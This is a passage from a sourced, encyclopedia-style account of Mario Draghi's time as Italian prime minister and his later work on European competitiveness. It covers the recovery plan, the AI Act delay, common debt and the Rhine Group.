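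Under the new fund, the EU paid a country when it had done what it agreed to do, whereas older EU funds mostly reimburse governments for their spending. The plan listed milestones, such as a law coming into force, and numerical targets, such as a number of nursery places. About twice a year, Italy could send the European Commission evidence that it had met the next group of milestones and targets. The Commission assessed the evidence, a committee of senior officials from the member states gave an opinion, and the Commission then released the money.

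| Payment | Condition | Amount | Date paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | Approval of the plan | €24.9 billion | August 2021 |
| First instalment | 51 milestones and targets | €21 billion | April 2022 |
| Second instalment | 45 milestones and targets | €21 billion | November 2022 |

Each instalment was nominally worth €24.1 billion, but the Commission withheld 13% to recover the advance. Draghi's government requested the second instalment on 28 June 2022, and the money arrived after he had left office. In total, his government secured almost €67 billion, about a third of the plan. It met every deadline, although the early ones were the easiest, because a government with a huge majority can pass laws much faster than it can build railways. The first 51 conditions covered reforms in areas such as public administration, procurement and justice, according to the Commission announcement carried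 by IEU Monitoring (2022).

The most ambitious reform was to the justice system. Italian civil cases were among the slowest in Europe, which made contracts hard to enforce and discouraged investment. The plan aimed to shorten civil proceedings by 40% and criminal proceedings by 25% between 2019 and mid-2026. The justice minister, Marta Cartabia, a former president of the Constitutional Court, simplified procedures and encouraged out-of-court settlements. The plan also paid for thousands of temporary assistants to help judges with research and drafting. Her criminal reform set time limits for appeals, normally two years for the first appeal and one year for the final one, after which the case would lapse. Prosecutors warned that serious cases would collapse, and the Five Star Movement obtained longer limits for mafia and other serious crimes.

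The competition reform was weaker. Draghi wanted to open up local services, taxis and beach concessions. The state had rented out the beaches cheaply for decades without tenders. Taxi drivers protested, and parliament removed the taxi article before passing the law in August 2022. The law did require tenders for the beaches, but Meloni's government later postponed them to 2027. The Bank of Italy has found that the competition measures had limited effects, according to Startmag's *What does Bankitalia think of the PNRR*.

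In November 2021 the government adopted a national artificial intelligence strategy for 2022 to 2024, with 24 policies on skills, research and the use of AI by companies and public bodies.

### Pandemic, budget and war

Draghi put an army general, Francesco Paolo Figliuolo, in charge of vaccinations within three weeks of taking office. By the end of April 2021, Italy was giving about 500,000 doses a day. From 15 October, all public and private sector workers had to show a health pass proving vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test. Employers had to suspend without pay anyone who didn't have one. No other large European country had gone so far. Supporters credited the rule with keeping businesses open that winter, while opponents objected that it made a person's wage depend on a medical choice. Workers could get tested instead of vaccinated, but they usually had to pay for a new test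 every two or three days.

The 2022 budget was expansionary. The deficit would have been 4.4% of GDP under existing policies, but the government set a target of 5.6%. It used part of the difference to fund about €8 billion of tax cuts, mostly on personal income. Two of the three main trade union federations held a general strike, arguing that the cuts did too little for the lowest paid.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Draghi supported sanctions and sent Ukraine weapons, although Russia supplied about 40% of Italy's gas imports. His most consequential contribution was helping to secure agreement on freezing the roughly $300 billion in reserves that the Russian central bank kept in Western currencies and institutions. The bank would still own these assets but could not sell them to defend the ruble. Officials in Washington and Brussels had prepared the measure, but according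 to a *Financial Times* reconstruction from that April, the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, still had questions about it on 26 February. Von der Leyen asked Draghi, who had known Yellen since she ran the Federal Reserve and he ran the ECB, to settle the details with her, and the two reached agreement that day, the newspaper reported. The freeze did not cause the lasting financial collapse that some had expected, because Russia imposed capital controls and kept earning money from oil and gas.

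Draghi travelled to Kyiv in June with the French and German leaders and supported Ukraine's bid to become a candidate for EU membership, which EU leaders granted a week later. New contracts, especially with Algeria, helped reduce Russia's share of Italian gas imports to below 25% by July, according to his own figures. He also pressed for an EU cap on gas prices. EU governments did not agree on one until December, after he had left office, and they set it so high that it never took effect.

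### Credibility and postponed choices

Draghi's reputation probably lowered Italy's borrowing costs, but it could not replace the support of the European Central Bank (ECB). His admirers say that he made Italy credible again and that this made everything else possible. Investors knew him as a former ECB president, and the spread between Italian and German ten-year yields fell below one percentage point within days of Mattarella's invitation to form a government, before Draghi had made any decision as prime minister. But the ECB was then buying Italian bonds on a vast scale under its pandemic programme. When it prepared to stop net purchases and raise interest rates in June 2022, the spread rose above two points with Draghi still in office.

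In July 2022 Draghi told parliament that Italy's economy had grown by 6.6% the previous year. Later revisions put growth at 8.9% in 2021 and 4.8% in 2022, according to OCPI's *Le valutazioni del governo sul PNRR*, an analysis by a public finance observatory at Milan's Catholic University. But GDP had fallen by almost 9% in 2020, and much of the growth came from businesses reopening after pandemic closures. OCPI cites government estimates that the recovery plan added only 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2021 and 0.4 in 2022. Draghi can claim some credit for the fast vaccination campaign that allowed Italy to reopen, but not for most of the rebound.

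The same caution applies to public debt, which fell from about 154% of GDP in 2020 to about 138% in 2022. In 2021 the average interest rate on the debt was about 2.5%, while nominal GDP grew by about 10%. Multiplied by the 2020 debt ratio, this gap alone lowered the ratio by more than 11 points, enough to outweigh a large primary deficit. In 2022 inflation accounted for much of the fall.

The debt ratio also fell partly because much of the cost of the Superbonus had yet to be added to the debt. Conte's government had introduced this tax credit in 2020, and it was worth 110% of the cost of making a home more energy-efficient. An owner who spent €50,000 received a credit of €55,000 and could sell it to a bank or the builder instead of waiting to deduct it from his taxes, so he had no reason to bargain over the price. The credits increased the recorded deficit when the work was done, but they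 increased the debt only in later years, as their holders used them to pay less tax. The scheme eventually cost well over €100 billion, roughly half of which had built up by the time Draghi left. Partly because of these credits, debt was back at 137.1% of GDP in 2025 and is likely to exceed 139% in 2027.

Draghi inherited the Superbonus and disliked it. In May 2022 he told the European Parliament that it removed any incentive to negotiate prices. His government acted against fraud and restricted the resale of credits, but its own 2022 budget extended the full 110% for apartment buildings to the end of 2023. Parliament struck out the income limit that the cabinet had proposed for owners of houses. In *Intervento del Presidente Draghi al Meeting di Rimini* (2022), he recalled his distinction between "good debt", which strengthens an economy, and "bad debt", which adds neither to output nor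 to fairness. The Superbonus produced a surge in construction, as Bulman notes in the OECD's 2026 survey of Italy, but its cost makes it hard to count as good debt.

The Superbonus fits a pattern that critics see in other policies. The government replaced an expensive early-retirement scheme with a slightly stricter one for a single year. It proposed updating the land registry's property values, which were decades out of date, but promised not to use the new ones for taxation. Its general tax reform never passed. Draghi's defenders say that no other Italian government could have done more with partners who agreed on so little. That is probably true, but it also means that the coalition's breadth, which supporters presented as its main strength, was one reason for the delays.

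Critics of Draghi's mandate object that voters had chosen neither him nor his programme, and that a coalition of almost every party left them with only one large opposition party. The government also called confidence votes on dozens of bills, a procedure that cuts off amendments. Defenders reply that an elected parliament had installed him and could remove him at any time, as it eventually did. Draghi conceded part of the objection in his speech of 20 July 2022, when he argued that a prime minister who has never faced the voters needs the widest possible support in parliament (Camera dei Deputati, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2022). This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he lacked legitimacy, but depending on such broad support gave each large party something close to a veto.

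### What became of the plan

The recovery plan was the main program Draghi left his successor, and economists still disagree about its value. In *An Evaluation of the Italian National Recovery and Resilience Plan*, Boeri and Perotti (2026) conclude that Italy treated it as "a spending race" and may finish with more debt and the same structural weaknesses. They say Italy rushed to take all the loans on offer before it had a coherent plan, and ministries hastily invented projects to use them. Governments then cut unrealistic targets, some by more than half.

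Leonardi (2026), in *Why Italy's NRRP Is Better Than It Looks*, accepts many of these points but defends the decision to borrow. The loans were long-term and cheap, and Italy could hardly refuse them after spending a decade asking for common European borrowing. He blames later governments for failing to redesign programmes conceived in a pandemic, and Meloni's for openly refusing to carry out some reforms. Leonardi was a senior economic official in Draghi's office, so he is defending work he took part in. His political argument for taking the money is still persuasive, but he does not show that ministries could spend it well. Conte's government had also planned to take all the loans, so Draghi confirmed that choice rather than originating it.

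On 30 November 2026 the Commission found that Italy had met all the plan's conditions and could receive the last €28.4 billion, subject to the usual committee opinion (*Italy completes €194b post-pandemic recovery plan, achieving all EU targets*, The Brussels Times, 2026). This is compatible with Boeri and Perotti's criticism, because the Commission judged Italy against the revised targets. For instance, Italy created more than 150,000 nursery and preschool places, but the original goal was over 260,000. The best evidence in Draghi's favour is that court proceedings became shorter. The Commission reported that civil proceedings were 50% shorter than in 2019 and criminal ones more than 30% shorter, both better than the original goals. Later ministers and judges share the credit, but the laws date from Draghi's government.

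Growth has been disappointing, at 0.9% in 2023, 0.8% in 2024 and 0.5% in 2025, according to OCPI. The government estimates that the plan added a full percentage point to growth in 2025, which implies that the economy would have shrunk without it. Either the plan was supporting a very weak economy or the estimates are too high. The Bank of Italy considers it too early to judge how much the reforms will add to growth in the long run.

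### The fall of the government

By early 2022 the parties were preparing for an election due within about a year. Draghi had indicated that he was available to succeed Mattarella as president, but the parties could not agree on a successor and re-elected Mattarella in January. The war in Ukraine then split the Five Star Movement. Conte, now its leader, wanted parliament to have more say over arms deliveries. The foreign minister, Luigi Di Maio, disagreed and left in June with about sixty members of parliament.

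On 14 July the Senate held a confidence vote on a decree that provided about €23 billion to help with high energy prices. Conte said the money was too little for struggling households, and his party, the Five Star Movement, also opposed a clause that cleared the way for a waste incinerator in Rome. Its senators stayed away from the vote. The government won by 172 votes to 39, but Draghi resigned that evening because his government had lost the unity it was based on. Mattarella rejected the resignation and sent him back to parliament.

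On 20 July Draghi asked the Senate whether the parties were ready to rebuild their pact, in a speech Reuters (2022) called "uncompromising". He listed the 55 conditions Italy had to meet by December for the next €19 billion, and warned that if Italy spent the money badly it could not ask for new common European instruments, which he would advocate again after leaving office. He also criticised those who supported violent protests against the competition law, which the right took as an attack on Matteo Salvini's League. The League and Berlusconi's Forza Italia offered to continue only in a new Draghi government without the Five Star Movement. Draghi refused and called a vote of confidence on a motion endorsing his speech. ANSA's *League, FI, M5S snub Draghi resolution confidence vote* (2022) reported that all three parties declined to take part. He won by 95 votes to 38 in a chamber of 321,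 and resigned for good the next morning.

Each side blamed another for the government's collapse. Draghi said that a party that withholds confidence from its own government makes a clear political choice, and that overlooking it would have invited others to do the same. The Five Star Movement said he had ignored its demands on living costs and then lectured it. The League and Forza Italia said that Conte had broken the pact and that Draghi had preferred Conte's party to theirs.

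Conte began the crisis, but the two right-wing parties ended the government. They knew that Draghi had ruled out governing without the Five Star Movement, and polls suggested that an early election would favour the right. Draghi was also more responsible for the outcome than his speech acknowledged. On 14 July, 172 senators had supported him, more than the 161 needed for an absolute majority, so he could have accepted the right's offer and stayed in office. He would then have led a narrower, more right-leaning government that no voter had chosen, which he had said an unelected prime minister should not do. At the election on 25 September, Brothers of Italy rose from 4% of the vote to 26%, and Meloni succeeded him on 22 October.

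## Adviser on European competitiveness, and his views on AI, since 2023

On 13 September 2023, less than a year after Draghi left office, Ursula von der Leyen announced in her annual address to the European Parliament that she had asked him for a report on the future of European competitiveness. She borrowed his phrase from 2012, promising that Europe would do "whatever it takes" to keep its edge. The role gave Draghi no authority. The Commission could ignore his proposals, and most of them would need the consent of parliament and national governments.

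Commission officials supplied much of the data. Draghi also consulted companies, trade associations, academics, trade unions and others, and listed them in the report. Business contributors outnumber unions and consumer groups on that list, which gave critics an early reason to suspect bias. He presented the report, *The future of European competitiveness*, on 9 September 2024, while von der Leyen was assembling her second Commission. She told her new commissioners to draw on it.

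### From productivity to common debt

The Draghi report starts with productivity, or output per hour of work. After adjusting for price differences, lower productivity in the EU accounted for about 70% of its gap in GDP per head with the United States. Draghi expected the EU's workforce to shrink by nearly 2 million people a year by 2040. If productivity kept growing at its average rate since 2015, about 0.7% a year, the EU's economy would be no larger in 2050 than when he wrote.

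He traced most of the divergence to technology. Excluding the tech sector, European productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity over twenty years. Europe had good researchers, but its young companies faced different rules in each country and had too little risk capital. Almost 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad.

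Energy and security made this weakness more expensive. European companies paid two to three times the American price for electricity, partly because gas plants often set the price for the whole market. Europe also depended on China for critical minerals and on the United States for defence and digital services. Draghi concluded that the EU needed far more investment:

| Purpose | Extra investment per year |
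|---|---|
| Energy and transport transition | €450 billion |
| Digital technology | €150 billion |
| Defence and security | €50 billion |
| Breakthrough innovation | €100–150 billion |
| Total | €750–800 billion |

The total came to 4.4–4.7% of the EU's 2023 GDP, compared with 1–2% a year for the Marshall Plan after the Second World War. In the Commission's simulations, investment on this scale raised output by about 6% within fifteen years. Private investors normally provide four-fifths of productive investment in Europe, but the simulations suggested that they would provide their share without government support only if the cost of capital fell by about 2.5 percentage points. Governments would therefore have to add money and incentives. For projects that benefit several countries, such as cross-border power grids and joint defence purchases, Draghi proposed common debt, issued by the EU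 as a whole. A government that pays for such a project alone gets only part of the benefit, so it tends to invest too little.

The sum has since grown to nearly €1.2 trillion a year for 2025 to 2031, according to an ECB estimate that Draghi cited in September 2025 and repeated in his Charlemagne Prize speech in Aachen the following May (Draghi (2026), in *Europe Can Again Turn Crisis Into Union*). Most of the increase is for defence, which governments mostly fund, so the public share of the total rose from 24% to 43%, and the annual public bill from roughly €190 billion to more than €500 billion. This makes the question of who borrows much harder to avoid than it was in 2024.

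### The AI Act and the call for a pause

Draghi saw AI as Europe's chance to recover ground it had lost in the first digital revolution. ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) highlighted this hope and his doubts about the AI Act. According to his 2024 figures, about 70% of the large general-purpose AI models built since 2017 came from the United States, and three American companies held more than 65% of the European cloud market. He wanted to give start-ups access to public supercomputers and to help established industries such as carmaking and pharmaceuticals develop AI for their own use.

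The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses. High-risk AI systems are those used where errors can harm safety or rights, such as in hiring or credit. They remain legal, but their providers must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heavier for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

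Draghi called the aims of the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) commendable. But he warned that their "complexity and risk of overlaps and inconsistencies" could hold back European AI companies, and said national authorities had applied the GDPR with "a large degree of fragmentation". He also complained that the AI Act imposes extra duties on models above a computing threshold "which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". The last complaint is odd, because lawmakers chose the threshold to capture the most capable models.

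A year later, speaking in Brussels on 16 September 2025, Draghi said that the AI Act's first bans had taken effect without major complications and that a code of practice had clarified what model developers had to do. But he said the next stage, on high-risk systems, should wait "until we better understand the drawbacks". He also wanted a radical simplification of the GDPR. According to Particle News' *Draghi urges EU to accelerate reforms and pause parts of AI law*, he feared that overregulation would slow adoption and innovation. He did not ask the EU to repeal the Act or to suspend its rules for the most powerful models.

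Two months later the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates. Most high-risk rules, including those on hiring and credit, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Draghi's speech strengthened the case for a delay, but it is difficult to say how much. More than forty chief executives had already asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The new dates also differ from what Draghi requested, because they do not depend on a better understanding of the drawbacks.

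### Growth, dependence and concentrated power

In Milan on 1 December 2025, Draghi said that Europe had "erected barriers to innovation and its adoption", as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Europe risks stagnation if it does not focus on artificial intelligence*. He pointed out that the United States had produced 40 major models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three. These figures count the models built and don't measure how good they were or how many Europeans used them.

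In his Aachen speech, Draghi said the United States was on track to spend about five times as much as Europe on building data centres by 2030, and that matching it could raise European demand for electricity by 20–30%. The high energy prices he had described in 2024 would make that difficult. He also argued that AI improves through use, so economies that deploy it first will pull "permanently ahead". This goes further than his evidence. Early users may well gain an advantage, but China began well behind the United States and has since become its closest competitor.

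Draghi made his most developed case for AI in the *Financial Times* on 11 September 2026. Forbes Italia's *L'Europa può avere l'AI senza oligarchi* (2026) summarised his argument as a claim that Europe can have AI without oligarchs if it invests in data and data centres. He cited ECB scenarios in which rapid adoption adds 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that does not come from more labour or capital. According to Radiocor's news agency summary, *Draghi*, he noted that this productivity had hardly grown in Europe since 2022 and called widespread AI adoption perhaps the most promising way to revive growth.

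Over ten years, the ECB's range adds up to output about 3 to 4% higher than otherwise. It would also provide most of the extra half-point of annual growth that Draghi asked for in Zurich three weeks later, when he discussed Europe's debts. But the estimate assumes that companies adopt AI quickly, which he says they are failing to do. His successor at the ECB, Christine Lagarde, gave the European Parliament the same range on 28 September (Torbidoni, 2026, *Lagarde mette in guardia dalla 'bolla' dell'IA*). Her figure doesn't independently confirm the estimate, since both come from the ECB. At the same hearing, she warned of an AI bubble and of the risks in corporate debt.

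In the *Financial Times* article, Draghi also gave his starkest warning about dependence. Europe controls little of the AI supply chain, and once its economy runs on AI, he wrote, losing access would be like exclusion from the American financial system, with "catastrophic" effects. He knew what such exclusion involves because he had helped to freeze Russia's reserves in 2022. But the quickest way for European companies to adopt AI is to buy American services, which increases the dependence he fears. He therefore wants Europe to build its own capacity at the same time. In the Zurich lecture on 1 October, he called on the EU to invest €100 billion in AI, about a twelfth of what he thinks Europe needs to invest in a single year (Adnkronos' *Draghi* (2026)).

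On 6 December 2026, accepting the Marion Dönhoff Prize in Hamburg, Draghi gave more attention to what AI might do to democracy. He said AI was changing how people produce and work, and raising new questions about "our capacity to make autonomous choices" (translated from LaPresse's *Draghi e il monito all'Ue* (2026)). He said Europe should use AI's full potential, aware of its benefits and dangers, without leaving itself at AI's mercy. It should do so without weakening the checks and balances that Europeans had built to keep power out of authoritarian hands, so that innovation need not concentrate power (il Giornale's *Il futuro è ancora nelle nostre mani* (2026)). He did not explain which rules would prevent this.

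Draghi names mostly economic and political risks: stagnation, foreign control, unequal wealth, environmental damage, and the loss of free choice. In Aachen he did not discuss whether people might lose control of advanced AI systems, or whether criminals and hostile states might use them for cyberattacks or weapons. Press accounts of the *Financial Times* article and the Hamburg speech mention neither subject. Von der Leyen had asked him about competitiveness, which explains much of the omission. The omission still matters for his advice on regulation, because an assessment that includes the costs of compliance but leaves out the most severe harms will tend to favour fewer rules.

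### Do the rules explain the lag?

The strongest part of Draghi's diagnosis is that Europe's weaknesses reinforce each other. A start-up that must deal with 27 legal systems grows slowly. Investors expect this and put their money elsewhere. Draghi said in Aachen that half the capital invested through European funds flows back to the United States. With fewer large technology companies, Europe has fewer customers for new chips and data centres, and less experience of using them. The productivity gap with the United States has also kept widening. In his *Financial Times* article, Draghi cited an estimate that American workers produced $9 more per hour than euro-area workers in 2018, and $21 more in 2025.

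Lagarde reached a similar diagnosis in August 2026. Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026) reports that she blamed limited access to capital, since European companies rely mostly on bank loans, and legal differences that make it costly to operate across borders. A single EU law can reduce such differences, so her argument only partly supports Draghi's complaints about regulation.

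There is little evidence that AI rules caused Europe's lag in AI. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and its first provisions applied only in February 2025, so it can hardly explain why Europe produced three major models in 2024. The high-risk rules have never applied. They may have discouraged some investors in advance, but Draghi has not shown how many. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford attributes Europe's weakness in technology to its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Draghi's own report lists many of the same causes.

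Draghi has better evidence on data protection. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) used records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. The European companies cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, as if data had become 20% more expensive. Draghi cited the 20% figure in his September 2025 speech. The study measures the cost to companies but not the value of the privacy people gained, and companies may have deleted data they had no good reason to keep.

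Digital rights groups objected to the AI Act delay because it postpones protection for people who cannot easily protect themselves. For example, a job applicant wrongly rejected by an automated system must wait sixteen months longer for the safeguards on training data and human oversight. Other laws, including the GDPR and bans on discrimination, still apply, but the applicant may never find out that a system made the mistake. Draghi replies that rules should be proportionate and that Europe should understand their effects before imposing them. This is reasonable where standards are missing, but weaker as a general argument, because there is little evidence of a rule's drawbacks until people have to follow it.

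### The dispute over common debt

Christian Lindner, then Germany's finance minister, rejected new common debt within hours of the report's publication. He said joint borrowing would not solve Europe's structural problems and that Germany would not agree to it. Governments with low debt fear that they will pay for others and that easy money will delay reform. Italy's experience gives these fears some support. Draghi had warned in 2022 that wasting the EU's recovery money would weaken the case for new common instruments, and economists have since called Italy's use of it a spending race.

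Draghi has adjusted his case but kept the proposal. In Aachen he said that the more Europe reforms, "the less it must rely on debt", national or common. A unified market would steer capital to the strongest companies, and governments would need to spend less propping up weak ones. He cited ECB research that puts the long-term gain at more than 3% if all member states moved closer to the best performers' level of integration, and IMF research that found subsidies in one country reduce growth in others.

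To get around opponents, he also proposes "pragmatic federalism", in which willing countries would go ahead together in areas such as energy, technology and defence, each with its voters' endorsement. His model is the euro, which some countries adopted before others. Smaller groups would reduce the threat of a veto, but they could leave out the countries with the most money. A group without Germany could borrow, but it would pay more than one that included it.

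Since the report appeared, the EU has borrowed jointly in response to war. In May 2025 the member states approved up to €150 billion in EU loans for defence purchases, and that December EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine, with Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic exempt from the cost. Neither decision creates the permanent funding for innovation that Draghi wanted.

### How much the EU has carried out

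The European Policy Innovation Council (EPIC), a Brussels think tank, tracks the report's 383 recommendations. In September 2025 it found that the EU had implemented 11.2% of them, or about 43, according to The Irish Times' *EU economy falls behind global rivals due to ‘complacency’, warns Mario Draghi* (2025). Particle News' *Draghi warns EU is falling further behind* reported that roughly another 20% were partly in place.

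Such a count shows delay but is a poor measure of economic effect, because it gives a minor change in procedure the same weight as a common capital market. One year is also short for EU legislation, which often takes two. Draghi nonetheless accused governments of complacency. Von der Leyen, who spoke before him at the same event, listed achievements on AI, defence and simpler rules, and urged member states and parliament to move faster (The Brussels Times). The Commission was also responsible for some of the delay. Von der Leyen told her competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, to bring forward new guidelines on company mergers, which Draghi had wanted so that European companies could grow larger.

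The EU has made the most progress where governments have to give up little. It has delayed parts of the AI Act and exempted many companies from sustainability reporting. The Commission has also proposed plans to encourage AI use in strategic sectors and to finance very large data centres. Integrating capital markets is harder because it would take powers from national supervisors. In Zurich, two years after the report was published, Draghi was still asking leaders to carry out its roadmap so that Europe could finance technology, clean energy and defence (Dagospia).

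### The Rhine Group

In late August 2026 Draghi and Patrick Collison, the Irish co-founder of the payments company Stripe, launched the Rhine Group to push for growth and innovation in Europe. They co-chair the group, and Luis Garicano, an economist and former liberal member of the European Parliament, runs it. Its founding statement, *A stronger, more competitive Europe*, describes meetings of leaders from government, universities and business, who read research papers in advance and talk under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

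Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, published a sharp criticism the same week. He accepts much of Draghi's diagnosis, including the dependence on America and China. But he argues that common borrowing, subsidies and simpler rules all shift money and power between countries and social groups, so governments have blocked them because they disagree politically, not because they lack expert advice (Alemanno (2026), in *Whose Europe Is Draghi’s Rhine Group Building?*). He also thinks the group chose a measure of failure that suits its remedy. Its statement opens by noting that only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies are European, and a reader who accepts this as the definition of failure will want bigger companies and fewer constraints on them.

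Alemanno's most concrete complaint is about the membership. Of 54 published members, he found only one from a country that joined the EU in 2004 or later, the former Estonian president Toomas Hendrik Ilves. The group has many bankers, investors and executives, but unions and consumer groups have no comparable presence. Collison sits on the board of Meta while leading a group worried about Europe's dependence on foreign platforms. Another member, Leopold Aschenbrenner, runs an investment fund focused on AI.

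Alemanno's claim that the group has a programme of deregulation is weaker because, as he acknowledges, it has not published one. He infers it from a 2025 essay in which Garicano and two other members wrote that the EU had "confused regulation with progress". Draghi's speeches that year also called for industrial policy and for choices approved by voters, which are not simply deregulation. The group presents itself as only "one of the places" where the work begins, and it has no formal power. The objection to private talks among influential people still applies, and resembles the one Draghi faced over the secret letter to Berlusconi in 2011. Unlike then, he has no bond purchases to offer, and governments can ignore the group's advice if they dislike it.
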